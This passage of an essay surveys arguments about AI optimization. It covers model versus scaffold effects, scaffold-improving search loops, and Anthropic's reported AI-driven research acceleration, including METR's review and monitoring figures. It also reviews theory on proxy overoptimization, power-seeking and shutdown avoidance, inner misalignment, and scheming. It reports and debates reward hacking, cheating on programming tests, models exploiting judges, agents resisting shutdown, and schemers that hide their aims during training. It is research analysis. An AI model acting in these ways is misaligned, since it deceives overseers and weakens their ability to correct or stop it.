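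Studies that make this kind of split have reached opposite results. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) estimated the effects of models and scaffolds across many benchmarks, adjusting for each benchmark's difficulty. Model effects spanned 0.451 in raw score and scaffold effects 0.087, a ratio of 5.2 to 1. But its equation has no interaction term, so it would miss the pattern in the example above. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) found that on long coding tasks, changing the scaffold produced 7.8 times as much variance as changing the model. In six of nine comparisons, changing the scaffold reversed the ranking of two models.

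The choice of models explains at least some of this disagreement. In the second study, changing the model within one scaffold moved the score by no more than five points. The models were nearly equal on these tasks, so almost any other change would matter more. A study that includes both strong and weak models will find that the choice of model matters more. Neither ratio describes how much scaffolds matter in general, because each depends on the range of models and scaffolds the researchers compared.

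Small samples add to the uncertainty. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) ran three models in four scaffolds on τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents. It tested each combination on only 15 tasks, once each. Changing the scaffold moved the score of GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, by 0.267, which is a difference of four tasks.

A scaffold's effect can also be small on average but large for a particular model and benchmark. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) analysed about 60,000 safety test results and found that the choice of scaffold explained only 0.5% of the variation in whether the outcome was safe. The interaction between scaffold and benchmark explained about three times as much. For one model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, the scaffold's effect reached 47.5 percentage points on a benchmark of truthful answering.

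### Selection loops outside the model

The scaffolds described so far stay the same from one task to the next. A developer can also let a program improve the scaffold by proposing changes, scoring them and keeping what works. The model's weights stay frozen, and the selection takes place outside the model.

In *MESA*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) optimize one part of a scaffold in this way. (The name is an acronym, unrelated to mesa-optimizers.) Their agent answers questions about long records of earlier work, such as hundreds of steps in a software project. The scaffold stores each record in five forms: a summary, a store of facts ordered by time, a graph of relations, an index that finds passages with similar meaning, and the raw log. Reading all five brings in distracting text, and the best combination depends on the kind of question. The scaffold therefore needs a selector, a small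 program that chooses which of the 31 possible combinations to read for each question.

The search starts with an archive containing one simple selector, which always reads all five forms. In each round, a language model receives the archive, its scores and the current selector's recurring errors, and writes three new selectors. One extends an approach that has worked, another uses an approach with few trials so far, and the third is meant to fix a recurring error. The system adjusts each selector on training questions, scores it on separate validation questions and adds it to the archive. When the budget runs out, the system returns the highest-scoring selector, which the researchers freeze and test on questions the search never used.

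The score is the accuracy of the answers minus a charge for the amount of text retrieved. To decide which approach to try next, the system calculates for each one

mean score + β√(log(N + 2)/(n + 1))

where n is the number of selectors it has tried with that approach, N is the number it has tried in total, and β sets how much it favours unfamiliar approaches. Suppose β is 0.1, and one approach has averaged 0.60 over eight trials while another scored 0.55 on its only trial. The first gets 0.60 + 0.05 = 0.65 and the second gets 0.55 + 0.11 = 0.66, so the system prefers the second, even though its score so far is lower. As the number of trials grows, the bonus shrinks and the average decides.

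The best selector beat the strongest competing method by 8.5% on the main benchmark and retrieved 41% less text than reading everything. Several parts of the system contributed to this result. The language model supplies the candidates, and if random edits replaced it, hardly any candidates would run. The scoring rule determines where the search goes. With a higher penalty for retrieved text, the same loop and language model would produce selectors that retrieve less. So by Flint's standard of retargetability, the system's target is in the scoring rule. The finished selector does no such search itself. It is like an amortized policy, except that the results of the optimization are in a short, readable program instead of a network's weights.

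A flaw in the scoring rule therefore becomes a flaw in the scaffold. On the main benchmark, Zhao and colleagues use the same language model to write the answers and to judge them. If the model tends to overrate a certain kind of wrong answer, the loop will favour selectors that lead to such answers. Testing on new questions wouldn't reveal the problem, because the same model judges those answers too.

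Loops of this kind can also move much further from a model's ordinary output than best-of-n sampling, because each round builds on the results of earlier ones. AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in 2025, uses such a loop to improve algorithms. Language models propose changes to a program, an automatic evaluator runs and scores the result, and a database stores promising programs for later proposals to build on.

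The Darwin Gödel Machine, also from 2025, applies such a loop to a coding agent's own scaffold. The agent edits the code that supplies its tools and prompts. The system then tests the new version on programming tasks and adds working versions to an archive from which later ones descend. The archive keeps versions that are not the best, because a weaker one sometimes leads to a better one several steps later. The share of tasks the agent solved on a standard benchmark rose from 20% to 50%. When people describe such a system as improving itself, the part that improves is the scaffold. The language model and the outer program that decides which versions to keep stay fixed.

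### Are an agent's goals in its scaffold?

If the scaffold can retarget a system, the system's goals may be in the scaffold. The philosophers Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenic Kirk-Giannini argued this in 2023 about language agents, which store their observations, plans and goals as text and call on a language model to reason about them. In an experiment from that period, researchers filled a simulated town with such agents. They used a line of text to give one agent the intention of holding a Valentine's Day party, and it invited the others.

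Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that the stored sentences function as beliefs and desires. The party-giver acts as it does because of the stored text, and it would act differently if someone changed that text. They conclude that language agents are safer than agents whose goals come from reinforcement learning. A developer can state the goal in ordinary language instead of finding a reward function that captures it, and can check what the agent is trying to do by reading its files. Training the language model matters mainly because it teaches the model to understand the sentences.

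Turner reached a related view by another route. Looking back on his 2022 essay about reward, he wrote that he no longer expected policy networks to become agents in their own right. He thought the AI systems with the greatest effect would combine language models with tools and scaffolding, and the models would be more like tools.

This is right about the choice of task. The coding agent repairs one customer's program because that program is in the prompt, and replacing a few lines of text would make it repair another's. But its behaviour also depends on how the model interprets the text, and on preferences that appear nowhere in the scaffold. When Højmark and colleagues taught o3 what its grader liked, the belief was in the weights and not in the prompt. Copies that had learned opposite things were given the same instructions but wrote different programs.

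Companies also train models to work inside scaffolds. If reinforcement learning rewards an agent for passing tests while its prompt is "repair the program", the agent can learn habits that go beyond the prompt's instructions and perhaps violate them. The stored goal might still be readable but predict the system's behavior less well. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's argument better fits the language agents that existed when they made it, most of which ran on models trained mainly to predict text and follow instructions.

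Another objection is that people may not be able to read the text. In the Standard harness, Astra carried its plans forward in notes that ARC Prize could inspect. Many were in a shorthand that the model invented as it played, such as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2", which stands for a sequence of changes to two of the game's mechanisms. ARC Prize's analysts worked out what the notes meant after some study. The Provider Adapter also preserves reasoning that ARC Prize can't see, and Astra scored at least 35.9 points higher with it at every level of effort. Developers who want the highest score therefore have a reason to give up some of the openness that Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini count on, at least toward outsiders.

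A weaker version of their argument can still hold. Keeping goals in text makes them easier to inspect and change, and a developer who has the choice should probably prefer this to leaving them in the weights. It doesn't follow that the text contains all of the system's goals, or that a model is only a tool because the software around it uses it as one.

### Bostrom's equation

An organization can improve an AI system by changing any of its parts, and it can use the system to help with the work. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* puts the contributions into one formula:

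rate of improvement in intelligence = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance

Bostrom's "optimization power" is the design effort that goes into making the system more intelligent, weighted by the quality of that effort, whereas Yudkowsky's bits measure how improbable a result is. Recalcitrance is how little the system improves for a given amount of optimization power. Bostrom divides optimization power among the system itself, the project building it and the rest of the world, which contributes things like better chips and published research. The crossover is his term for the point at which the system's own contribution exceeds the others.

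Suppose people contribute a constant power of 1, the system contributes 0.1 times its intelligence I, and recalcitrance is 1. The rate of improvement is then 1 + 0.1I, which is 1.1 when I is 1 and 2 at the crossover, when I is 10. The rate keeps climbing after that, and long-run growth is exponential. If recalcitrance instead rises with I and equals 1 + 0.1I, the rate stays at 1. The system eventually does nearly all of the work, but progress never speeds up because each further improvement is harder to find.

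The equation can't forecast anything, because nobody has units for its quantities and the result depends entirely on the curves one assumes. But it is useful for identifying what an argument depends on. The claim that AI will soon do most AI research is about the system's share of the optimization power. To conclude that progress will therefore become explosive, one also needs a claim about recalcitrance, which requires separate evidence.

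The equation also assumes a single system whose intelligence is rising. In a 2019 report on what he calls comprehensive AI services, Eric Drexler argues that progress need not take that form. Separate AI services could take over the many tasks of AI research, such as proposing designs, writing code, preparing data and testing results. Research would accelerate as the services improved one another, without any single agent improving itself or having that goal, and people and organizations would still choose what to build.

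Critics of this picture reply that many customers want one general agent that acts on its own, and that a collection of narrow services might behave like an agent once someone connects them. Kenton and colleagues' actor and critic illustrate the second point, since neither component alone aims to influence the reward but together they do. These are persuasive arguments about what could happen, but they don't refute the services picture as a description of how AI research is speeding up now.

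### How much of AI research does AI do?

Most of the evidence comes from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. In September 2026, the company reported that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, according to Campbell's *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (2026). According to *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, Anthropic sorted about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July into a tree of 542 categories. Claude then studied how the staff carried out each kind of task, and separate copies of Claude rated it on a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy. Claude "leads" a task if it can do most of it from a high-level request while a person only supervises. The share was below 1% in February. No task was rated fully autonomous, and AI was at least a collaborator in more than 90% of the work.

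This is a company's account of itself, and its own product did the rating. Even if the ratings are right, the share of tasks AI leads doesn't measure how much faster the research goes. If all tasks took the same time and the 26% became instantaneous while the rest took as long as before, the work would finish about 1.35 times as fast. The true figure could be higher, because AI also speeds up tasks people still lead, or lower, if nobody was waiting for the results of the tasks AI leads.

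Measures of output have a similar problem. Anthropic reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Thomas Kwa of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI risk, argues that under standard economic assumptions, this implies that coding agents have more than doubled what a researcher gets done, not multiplied it by eight (Kwa 2026). For instance, if research output depended equally on code and on everything else, and everything else stayed the same, eight times the code would multiply output by √8, or about 2.8. Kwa assumes that each new line is worth as much as an old one, and others at METR disagree with his conclusion.

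A third approach is to look at how fast the finished models improve. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a threshold of this kind from Anthropic's safety policy. It requires as much progress in one year as two years would bring at the baseline pace. It must also be plausible that automation, not just more staff or computing power, accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to produce further acceleration if it continues. In Bostrom's terms, these conditions concern the total rate of improvement, the system's share of the optimization power, and whether recalcitrance will cancel later gains.

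In August 2026, Anthropic said that the acceleration was less than twofold. METR, which saw the unpublished version of the company's report, disagreed about how far below two it was. Zinner reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the private figures. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that the company's models had already crossed the threshold in mid-July, though most of the researchers involved, at both METR and Anthropic, leaned toward thinking they had not.

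That review was part of a larger assessment, for which METR spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that since October 2025 Anthropic's models had been improving at about 1.9 times their rate from March 2024 to October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Anthropic measured this with its own version of an index that combines many benchmarks. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's wider range for the overall speed-up, from 1.3 to 3.

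The result depends on which models are counted. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi notes that someone looking only at released models could argue that one model brought a jump and the pace otherwise stayed the same. The acceleration becomes clear once three internal models that Anthropic had not released are included. The result also depends on the baseline. METR warns that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, so part of the doubling may be a return to normal. The index covers tasks that are easy to check and may overstate progress on other work.

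### What caused the acceleration?

METR attributes about 80% of the speed-up to the use of AI in research, but calls this number very uncertain. It is confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause. According to Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, METR thinks a burst of hiring, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration but can't explain why it has lasted. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't fully check this reasoning by elimination. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the removals by saying that explaining what drives the speed-up would help others go faster. He agreed that AI was speeding up the research but found it hard to say by how much, according to ETV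 Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

The 80% is a share of the acceleration, not of the research. If progress used to run at 1 unit a year and now runs at 1.9, the increase is 0.9. Eighty percent of that is 0.72, or about 38% of the current pace. The rest comes from people, computing power and earlier tools. Claude would not achieve even the 38% alone, because most of the gain comes from people using it as an assistant. The research would slow without the model and stop without the people. The system's and the project's contributions interact, like those of a model and a scaffold that work well only together, and Bostrom's sum has no term for an interaction.

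In informal polls in October, Anthropic's employees estimated that the latest internal model made them about twelve times as productive, while the company's models improved about twice as fast. METR treats the polls as very weak evidence, because people answered with little thought and one person's speed-up is not the company's. If the twelvefold figure were roughly right, most of the extra effort would run into some other limit, such as computing power for experiments or the difficulty of the remaining problems. A believer in rapid takeoff would have to argue that such limits will ease. METR saw no evidence of significant bottlenecks over the next twelve months, but said that it had little confidence in this conclusion and that its understanding of bottlenecks had changed several times.

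So far, the pattern looks more like Drexler's account than like a single agent rewriting itself. Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October, and its staff and existing models work together to build the next ones. But METR sees signs that fully autonomous contributions will soon play a larger part. On 10 November, Anthropic declared that it had met its threshold. It said it based this decision on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models. Benchmark scores show an acceleration only after the research that caused it is over, so a company that waits for them will learn of the acceleration late.

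Zinner adds that Anthropic's filing warns of a loss of visibility into the company's own processes, which "may become difficult for any individual or group of humans to understand and control". The organization contributes supervision as well as effort, but its staff can't supervise much of this work directly. In August 2026, Anthropic's automatic monitors blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion agent decisions, IT之家 reports. Other monitors select roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for a closer look, and human reviewers see about 50 of those.

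## Which optimizer does each risk argument need?

Even with careful measurements, it is hard to tell how much of an AI system's performance comes from its training, the model, the scaffold or the people who build them. Many writers on AI risk don't separate these contributions. They refer to "optimization pressure", which could describe any of them, so the reader has to work out which process the writer means.

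### Four meanings of one phrase

Sometimes optimization pressure means the strength of selection in training. Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026), in *How to post-train on a surrogate*, give this meaning an exact value. They describe training as a trade-off between earning reward and staying close to the original model, and train their models "at optimization pressure β". In the ideal case, the trained model gives an answer x the probability

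π_r(x) ∝ π(x) e^(βr(x))

Here π is the original model, r is the reward and ∝ means "proportional to". If β is 0, training changes nothing. If β is 2, each extra point of reward makes an answer e² (about 7.4) times as likely relative to the others. The value of β means little without the scale of the reward, because doubling every reward has the same effect as doubling β. *We need to RL less* uses the phrase in the same sense, but without a number, when it attributes cheating by recent models to "so much optimization pressure on programming and other capabilities that there is no slack".

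"Optimization pressure" can also refer to how much people search and filter while the model stays the same. Researchers looking for signs of misalignment may try thousands of prompts and keep the worst transcripts. Redwood Research's *To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral* warns that this could get "any model to look misaligned with enough optimization pressure". *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) calculates the "degree of optimization" in best-of-n sampling from n, the number of answers drawn.

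In other writing, the optimization pressure comes from a capable model. Writers usually call this "optimization power", but they use both phrases in similar warnings. Alex Turner mentions one such warning, which he associates with Yudkowsky and doesn't share: "Unforeseen optima are extremely problematic given high amounts of optimization power." The worry is that a very capable system will find a way to satisfy its goal that nobody thought to rule out.

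Finally, the phrase can refer to how improbable a desired outcome is. One essay discusses asking a language model to write what alignment researchers will publish years from now. If the model assigns humanity a 1-in-32 chance of surviving advanced AI, then humanity "would need 5 bits of optimization pressure in order to make it", since log₂ 32 is 5. A reader replied that improbable requests don't always require much optimization. A particular sequence of twenty rainy and sunny days may have a one-in-a-million chance, or about 20 bits, but a model can describe that weather without steering toward anything.

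The amounts of filtering, training and capability can vary independently. Keeping the best of a million answers from a weak model involves a lot of filtering, no training and little capability. A strong model answering a routine question involves little filtering and a lot of capability. *Clarifying Thoughts on Optimizing and Goodhart Effects* calls it difficult to say "how much optimization pressure is being applied", and suggests that people may be trying to combine incompatible models of what optimization is.

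### The charge of word games

In his 2024 essay *Dreams of AI alignment*, Turner accuses writers on AI risk of reasoning from suggestive words. He draws on an old memo that criticized AI programmers for giving a routine a name like UNDERSTAND and then half believing that it understood something. The memo advised them to call the routine G0034 and then try to convince somebody that G0034 understands. Turner lists terms he thinks are similarly misleading, including "reward", "agent", "mesa objective" and "optimization pressure". He adds that much of the case for AI accident risk comes down to "a set of subtle word ...".

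One of his examples is the phrase "AIs are incentivized to", when the writer is talking about a reward function. He thinks it reverses the causality, since reward shapes the AI but the AI probably won't try to maximize reward. The phrase "optimization pressure" might mislead in a similar way. Someone might argue that training puts enormous optimization pressure on reward, that strong optimizers find extreme solutions, such as taking over the machinery that assigns the reward, and that the trained model will therefore try to take it over. The first premise is about gradient descent and the second is about systems that choose among plans, so the argument connects them only by using "optimization" for both.

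Confusing what training rewards with what the model does can also make AI look safer than it is. Turner's list includes the claim that language models are "predictors", which people use to argue that a model only predicts human values and doesn't act on them. Training did reward prediction, but we can't infer from that what the model does when a scaffold runs its output as commands.

Most of the people who replied accepted that the vocabulary is loose, but one denied that the case for risk depends on it, and asked Turner whether an argument by the researcher Ajeya Cotra did. Cotra argues that an AI trained by human feedback may eventually find that seizing control is the best way to get reward. Turner thought she leaned heavily on the word "reward". The commenter proposed replacing it with "thing that resulted in reinforcement" and claimed that the argument would stand just as well. This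 is a good test, and I think Cotra's argument passes it in that it remains intelligible. But changing the word doesn't settle whether the AI would pursue such a thing in new circumstances, which depends on how training generalizes.

Another reader asked for worked examples in which a substantial part of the case was wordplay. Turner gave none in the essay, and told a commenter that he had not meant it to support the claim about word games, though he still believed the claim. A shorter version, *Danger of suggestive terminology*, keeps the list but omits the claim.

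A commenter called mesaoptimizer, who no longer endorses the concept of a mesa-optimizer, argued that discarding a vague term can lose valuable information, and that using one does no harm as long as people don't confuse it with something more precise, such as the actual process of gradient updates. Experienced readers work out what the term means in each context, which is why Turner's complaint can seem trivial. But mesaoptimizer doubted that such improvised translation is good enough for research, and suspected that some senior researchers had confused the vague term with the precise one and that others had then deferred to them.

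Others discussing *Dreams of AI alignment* suggested ways to catch the mistake. One was to criticize arguments, not words, since someone who says that the purpose of reinforcement learning is to maximize reward may mean something true. Another was to ask for a typical example and check whether the argument holds for it. If someone claims that unbounded optimization leads to world takeover, the example might be an AI that wants to make as many left shoes as possible. A sceptic can then ask why anyone would expect a trained model to want that. Asking for a definition may be less useful, because people often define a word differently from the way they use it.

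Turner answered that bad words make bad arguments more likely, especially among newcomers, and that he had probably lost about 3,000 hours to them. Another commenter wondered why English uses "maximize" both for making something large and for trying to make it large. Many of the disputed arguments depend on that difference. One way to check an argument is to replace "optimization pressure" with the name of a process in every sentence, then see what other assumptions the conclusion needs.

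### Pushing on a flawed proxy

A developer wants good answers but in practice can only optimize a score that stands in for their quality. If the score overrates some bad answers, optimizing it hard enough will produce those answers. The optimizer could be training, filtering or a program that rewrites prompts, and the argument requires no other optimizer.

In a simple case from Dandapanthula and colleagues, a model writes good answers 99.9% of the time, and an automatic judge mistakenly scores bad answers one point higher than good ones. On the model's ordinary output, the judge looks almost perfect because bad answers are so rare. But training multiplies the odds of a bad answer by e^β. At β = 5, the model writes bad answers about 13% of the time, and at β = 10 about 96% of the time. The calculation doesn't require the model to have any internal representation of the judge.

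The paper also analyses how to repair the judge before training. Suppose there are 100 different bad answers, and a human label corrects the judge only on the labelled answer. At β = 10, the paper's theorem implies that after labelling 70,000 of the model's ordinary answers, training would still, with 95% probability, produce a model that writes bad answers at least 72% of the time. If the labelled answers instead come from a distribution that favours answers training could make common, about 1,500 labels are enough to find all the errors with the same probability. The case is stylized, but it shows why checking a model's normal behaviour reveals little about how training on a flawed score will change it.

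Wahi (2026) argues in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* that an optimizer "need not explicitly represent the evaluator's weakness" to exploit it, and only has to keep what scores well. In a production system he describes, an automatic change to a prompt raised the share of explanations that a judge accepted from 23.1% to 80.0% by adopting vocabulary the judge favoured, but the system became no more precise at identifying defects. This happened without any change to the system's weights, and neither the prompt nor the scoring rule was capable of having desires.

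More optimization pressure doesn't always make things worse. Wahi notes that a score that is wrong by the same amount for every answer still ranks the answers correctly, so selecting on it does no harm. The risk argument therefore needs the premise that the score's errors favour behaviour the optimizer can reach. The overoptimization experiments support this premise for the reward models they tested, and cheating on programming tests supports it for a common kind of training.

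Bad answers could lead to a catastrophe only if people rely on them for something important and don't notice the decline. A commenter on Turner's essay thought that about half of the existential risk from misaligned AI comes from scheming, and the rest from other causes, including this kind of gradual failure. In a gradual failure, the dangerous optimizer might be a company or an economy that keeps rewarding measures that no longer track what people care about, and the model would not need goals of its own.

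### Power-seeking theorems

Power-seeking arguments start from the observation that the same means, such as resources, freedom of action and staying switched on, are useful for many different goals. Turner, Smith and colleagues proved a version of this in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021). Suppose an agent can shut down, which leads to outcome A, or keep running and then choose between outcomes B and C. We can assign rewards of 1, 2 and 3 to these outcomes in six ways. The agent does best to keep running in four of them, and to shut down only in the two where A has the highest reward.

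If continuing to run gave access to ten outcomes instead of two, shutting down would be best for only one in eleven orderings of the rewards. The theorem extends this kind of counting to larger environments with suitable symmetries. "Power" here means roughly how well an agent can do on average across many possible reward functions.

The proof is about policies that are optimal for a reward function and doesn't cover training. To apply it to a trained model, we have to assume that the model acts optimally for its reward even in situations it has never encountered, which Turner's later essay on reward gives reasons to doubt. Also, the proof's claim about "most" rewards refers to the set of all possible rewards. Developers don't choose a reward at random, and a company that wants an assistant to stop when told will reward stopping.

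*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend to Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) drops the requirement of optimality. It requires only that the decision procedure be retargetable, meaning that changing its parameters can aim it at different outcomes. An agent that picks its best outcome 60% of the time, its second best 30% and its worst 10% usually keeps running in four of the six cases above. An agent that always shuts down out of habit is not retargetable, so the result doesn't apply to it.

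The decision procedure could be a whole training process, with the reward function as its adjustable parameter. Training would then produce power-seeking agents for most reward functions, provided that the training process is retargetable in the required way. This is closer to how developers build agents, but it does not settle which rewards they choose or what the resulting agent does outside its training tasks.

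Krakovna and Kramar (2023) address the second problem in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*. They assume that an agent learns a goal from the set of goals compatible with its training rewards. Those rewards constrain how the agent values situations that came up in training, but leave open how it values others. Under their assumptions, Krakovna and Kramar prove that a trained agent is likely to avoid shutdown when it faces that choice in a new situation. For example, if its goal were equally likely to rank shutdown and ten unfamiliar outcomes in any order, shutdown would come first only one time in eleven, so the agent would probably avoid it.

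This correctly places the optimization inside the trained agent. But the theorem assumes that the agent has learned a goal, pursues it competently in a new situation, and that the goal is like a random draw from all the goals compatible with training. Current language agents fit the last assumption badly. As a commenter on Turner's essay observed, their goals are mostly instructions in ordinary language, so one would have to ask which instructions shutdown would interfere with and how the model interprets them.

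Turner also objects to treating an agent's eventual goal as arbitrary. He imagines an agent that cares about dogs in some situations and diamonds in others. If it daydreams about dogs while working, it ends up with fewer of both, so it has reason to settle on a consistent way of trading them off. But it would reject a rule if it could foresee that the rule would fill the universe with things that are barely dogs. Turner accepts that many such agents may end up maximizing some utility function, but argues that their earlier values would constrain which one. A commenter was not persuaded that this would make the agents safe, since they might still become dangerous optimizers by human standards.

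The informal version of the argument doesn't assume that goals are random. An agent told to repair a program can't finish if someone switches it off, so an agent that plans ahead has a reason to keep running unless it also cares about the instruction to stop. This version assumes that the agent works out what it needs to do to complete its task, and that nothing in its training outweighs the reason to keep running. This is plausible for capable agents, but the theorems don't establish it.

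### Inner misalignment

Hubinger and colleagues based the argument for inner misalignment on the distinction that Turner accuses others of losing. In *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019), they ask under what circumstances a learned model will be an optimizer, and how its objective will differ from the loss function used in training. Their premises describe the training process, but their conclusion requires a second optimizer inside the trained model, whose objective may differ.

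Their main reason for expecting a trained network to do its own optimizing is that some tasks have many varied instances. Suppose a network has to solve mazes, and each solution consists of twenty left-or-right choices. Training has to supply 20 bits for each route, or 20,000 bits for 1,000 mazes. If a general search procedure takes 5,000 bits to specify, it takes fewer bits than storing the routes beyond 250 mazes, and it also solves new ones. These numbers are only illustrative, but selection for good results could favour a network that does some optimizing of its own for this reason.

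The argument also depends on the network having the wrong objective. Many objectives can lead to the same behavior during training. Mikulik's maze agent, for example, could be looking for doors or for red things. In a new environment, a network that searches well for ways to achieve the wrong objective would remain competent, while a network with a poor set of habits might just fail. A reader of *Optimisation* summarized its main idea as selective optimization finding "predictive optimizers (with a different objective)".

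Langosco, Koch and colleagues gave an example of the wrong target in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022). They trained an agent on CoinRun, a platform game, with the coin always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent could still jump over obstacles and avoid enemies, but it usually ran past the coin to the end. Running right may have been a habit, so the experiment supports the claim about wrong targets but doesn't show an internal search.

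The evidence for the search comes mainly from the Sokoban and chess networks, and it makes the first half of the argument more credible than it was in 2019. It doesn't yet show how often training a large language model produces a search with a stable objective, or how far that objective would be from what the developers intended.

Some of the danger doesn't depend on the search. Barnett's spacecraft lands in the wrong place because its rules of thumb no longer fit, and a fleet of such craft could do a lot of damage. The search matters more for the worst outcomes, where the system has to find effective ways to get around people trying to stop it.

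### Evolution and the sharp left turn

Natural selection favoured genes that left more copies of themselves, yet people use contraception and many choose to have no children. Yudkowsky and others take this as evidence that selecting hard for a goal doesn't produce minds that pursue it. Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, also predicts a "sharp left turn", when an AI's abilities will start to generalize to many new domains, as those of humans did, but its good behaviour won't.

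The premises are about evolution, which selects genomes, and human brains, which learn during a lifetime. The conclusion is about gradient descent and trained networks. Connecting them requires the assumption that gradient descent relates to a network as evolution relates to a person.

Pope, in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, rejects this because the optimization was distributed very differently. He argues that human abilities took off because within-lifetime learning received billions of times more optimization power than evolution, but what each brain learned was lost at death until people could pass substantial knowledge to their successors, which let it accumulate. As a rough check, a generation of 25 years lasts about 800 million seconds, so a brain that adjusted its connections once a second would make about 800 million changes for every round of natural selection.

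In AI development, gradient descent changes the weights that later produce the behaviour, and developers keep those weights. Pope therefore thinks AI systems have already had their equivalent of the turn. He argues that a trained network is more like a brain after years of learning, and that evolution is more like the developers' search for better architectures and training settings. That search has far fewer steps than training. His objection weakens the inference from evolution to a sudden jump in ability, but it doesn't rule out a jump for another reason.

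*Selective breeding as an alternate analogy for gradient* compares training to dog breeding. Breeders selected dogs for good behaviour in the environments where the dogs actually lived, so saying that dogs were optimized for genetic fitness is misleading. Breeders can also stop and check the animals as they go, and developers could do the same by improving a model's behaviour and abilities together.

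The comparison with dog breeding fits AI training better in one respect, because people choose what to reward, but it is less reassuring than it looks. Breeders who selected for flat faces also got dogs that struggle to breathe, which is another example of the flawed-proxy problem. Breeders were also much cleverer than their dogs. If a model learns what its trainers are looking for, its good behaviour under inspection is weaker evidence than a dog's.

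Defenders of the evolution analogy can fall back on a modest claim, that selection for one thing can produce a capable mind that pursues another. Human beings are an existence proof, and neither Pope's objection nor the breeding analogy affects that claim. But we can't infer from the human case how probable this outcome is, whether it is typical, or whether gradient descent, which corrects the weights directly, would usually do better.

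Steve Byrnes has defended a stronger version, in which the optimization that matters is the system's own continued learning after the original training has ended. People went from stone tools to spacecraft mainly by figuring things out for themselves, without training data from a more advanced civilization. An AI that keeps learning in this way, with little supervision, might also leave behind the conditions in which its developers shaped its behaviour.

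Scaffolds that keep notes and code, and models that help to train their successors, are early steps toward such accumulation. But people still direct that work, choose the training data and discard versions that misbehave. So the analogy depends on a forecast of how much of this supervision will remain, and evidence about evolution can't provide that forecast.

### Scheming and counting arguments

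The philosopher Joe Carlsmith uses "schemer" to mean a model that behaves well in training because it expects this to help it gain power later. His report *Scheming AIs* (2023) puts the probability of this outcome at about 25%, assuming that developers use ordinary methods to train goal-directed models sophisticated enough to scheme. The optimizer in the argument's premises is training, but the conclusion requires a model that plans beyond its training and hides its aims.

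One reason to expect schemers is that many different goals would lead to the same behaviour. A model that wants to make paperclips in twenty years and one that wants to fill the oceans with statues both have reason to get high reward now, so that developers release them. A model that behaves well because it shares its developers' aims needs a much more specific goal. If there are many more schemers than honest models among those that score well, training would seem more likely to produce a schemer. Carlsmith doesn't put much trust in exact counts, but he defends a looser version of the argument. There seem to be many ways for training to produce a schemer, so the possibility deserves substantial weight unless we have a reason to exclude it.

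Nora Belrose and Pope replied in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024) that the same reasoning makes a false prediction. Suppose a task has 16 possible inputs, each with a yes-or-no answer, and training covers ten of them. The other six answers can be anything, so 2⁶ = 64 functions fit the training data, and only one gets everything right. Counting therefore predicts that a trained network will get all six right about 1.6% of the time. Real networks generalize far better than such counting suggests, because training doesn't choose evenly among the functions that fit.

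Hubinger replied that we should count the programs or weight settings that implement each function, giving more weight to simple ones, rather than the functions themselves. Such a count does predict that networks generalize. Counting remains a usable method on this view, but an argument for scheming must now show that a schemer's way of producing good behaviour is simpler, for a real network under real training, than an honest model's way. A huge number of possible bad goals isn't enough to show this.

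Stronger selection on training behaviour can't distinguish a schemer from an honest model that behaves identically, because both get the same rewards. An argument that training favours schemers over other high scorers therefore needs a claim about how networks learn.

Turner and Hubinger argued over this point after Carlsmith's report appeared. Hubinger had suggested that deceptive alignment, another name for scheming, could be the simplest way for a model to perform well in training. Turner thought this assumed that the model needs to do well, as if it would not survive without an almost perfect score. He said people often imagine two algorithms in English, judge that the second would get a lower loss, and conclude that gradient descent will choose it.

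He gave several reasons to distrust this. Developers often stop training early to save computing power. A small network can reach a lower loss by imitating a larger one than by training on the data from scratch until it stops improving, so ordinary training evidently doesn't find the lowest loss available. Even the best theoretical bounds he knew of were for simple tasks, such as recognizing handwritten digits.

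Hubinger replied that training selects for models that do well, but doesn't specifically select for models that are trying to do well. An honest model could score just as highly without thinking about training at all. He assumed the level of performance that developers will get from powerful models, then asked which kind of network could most easily reach it, given the biases of gradient descent. He thought some hard tasks would require so much reasoning that a deceptive model might be competitive.

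Turner found this argument more reasonable than the usual one, but denied that we know gradient descent trades off loss and simplicity in the way it requires. He also thought Hubinger switched between a weak claim about evidence and a strong claim about pressure. Another participant agreed that training doesn't select for algorithms that internally optimize the loss, but thought it obviously selects for algorithms with low loss. Turner asked what observable fact the second claim describes, and whether one could state it without the phrase "selects for".

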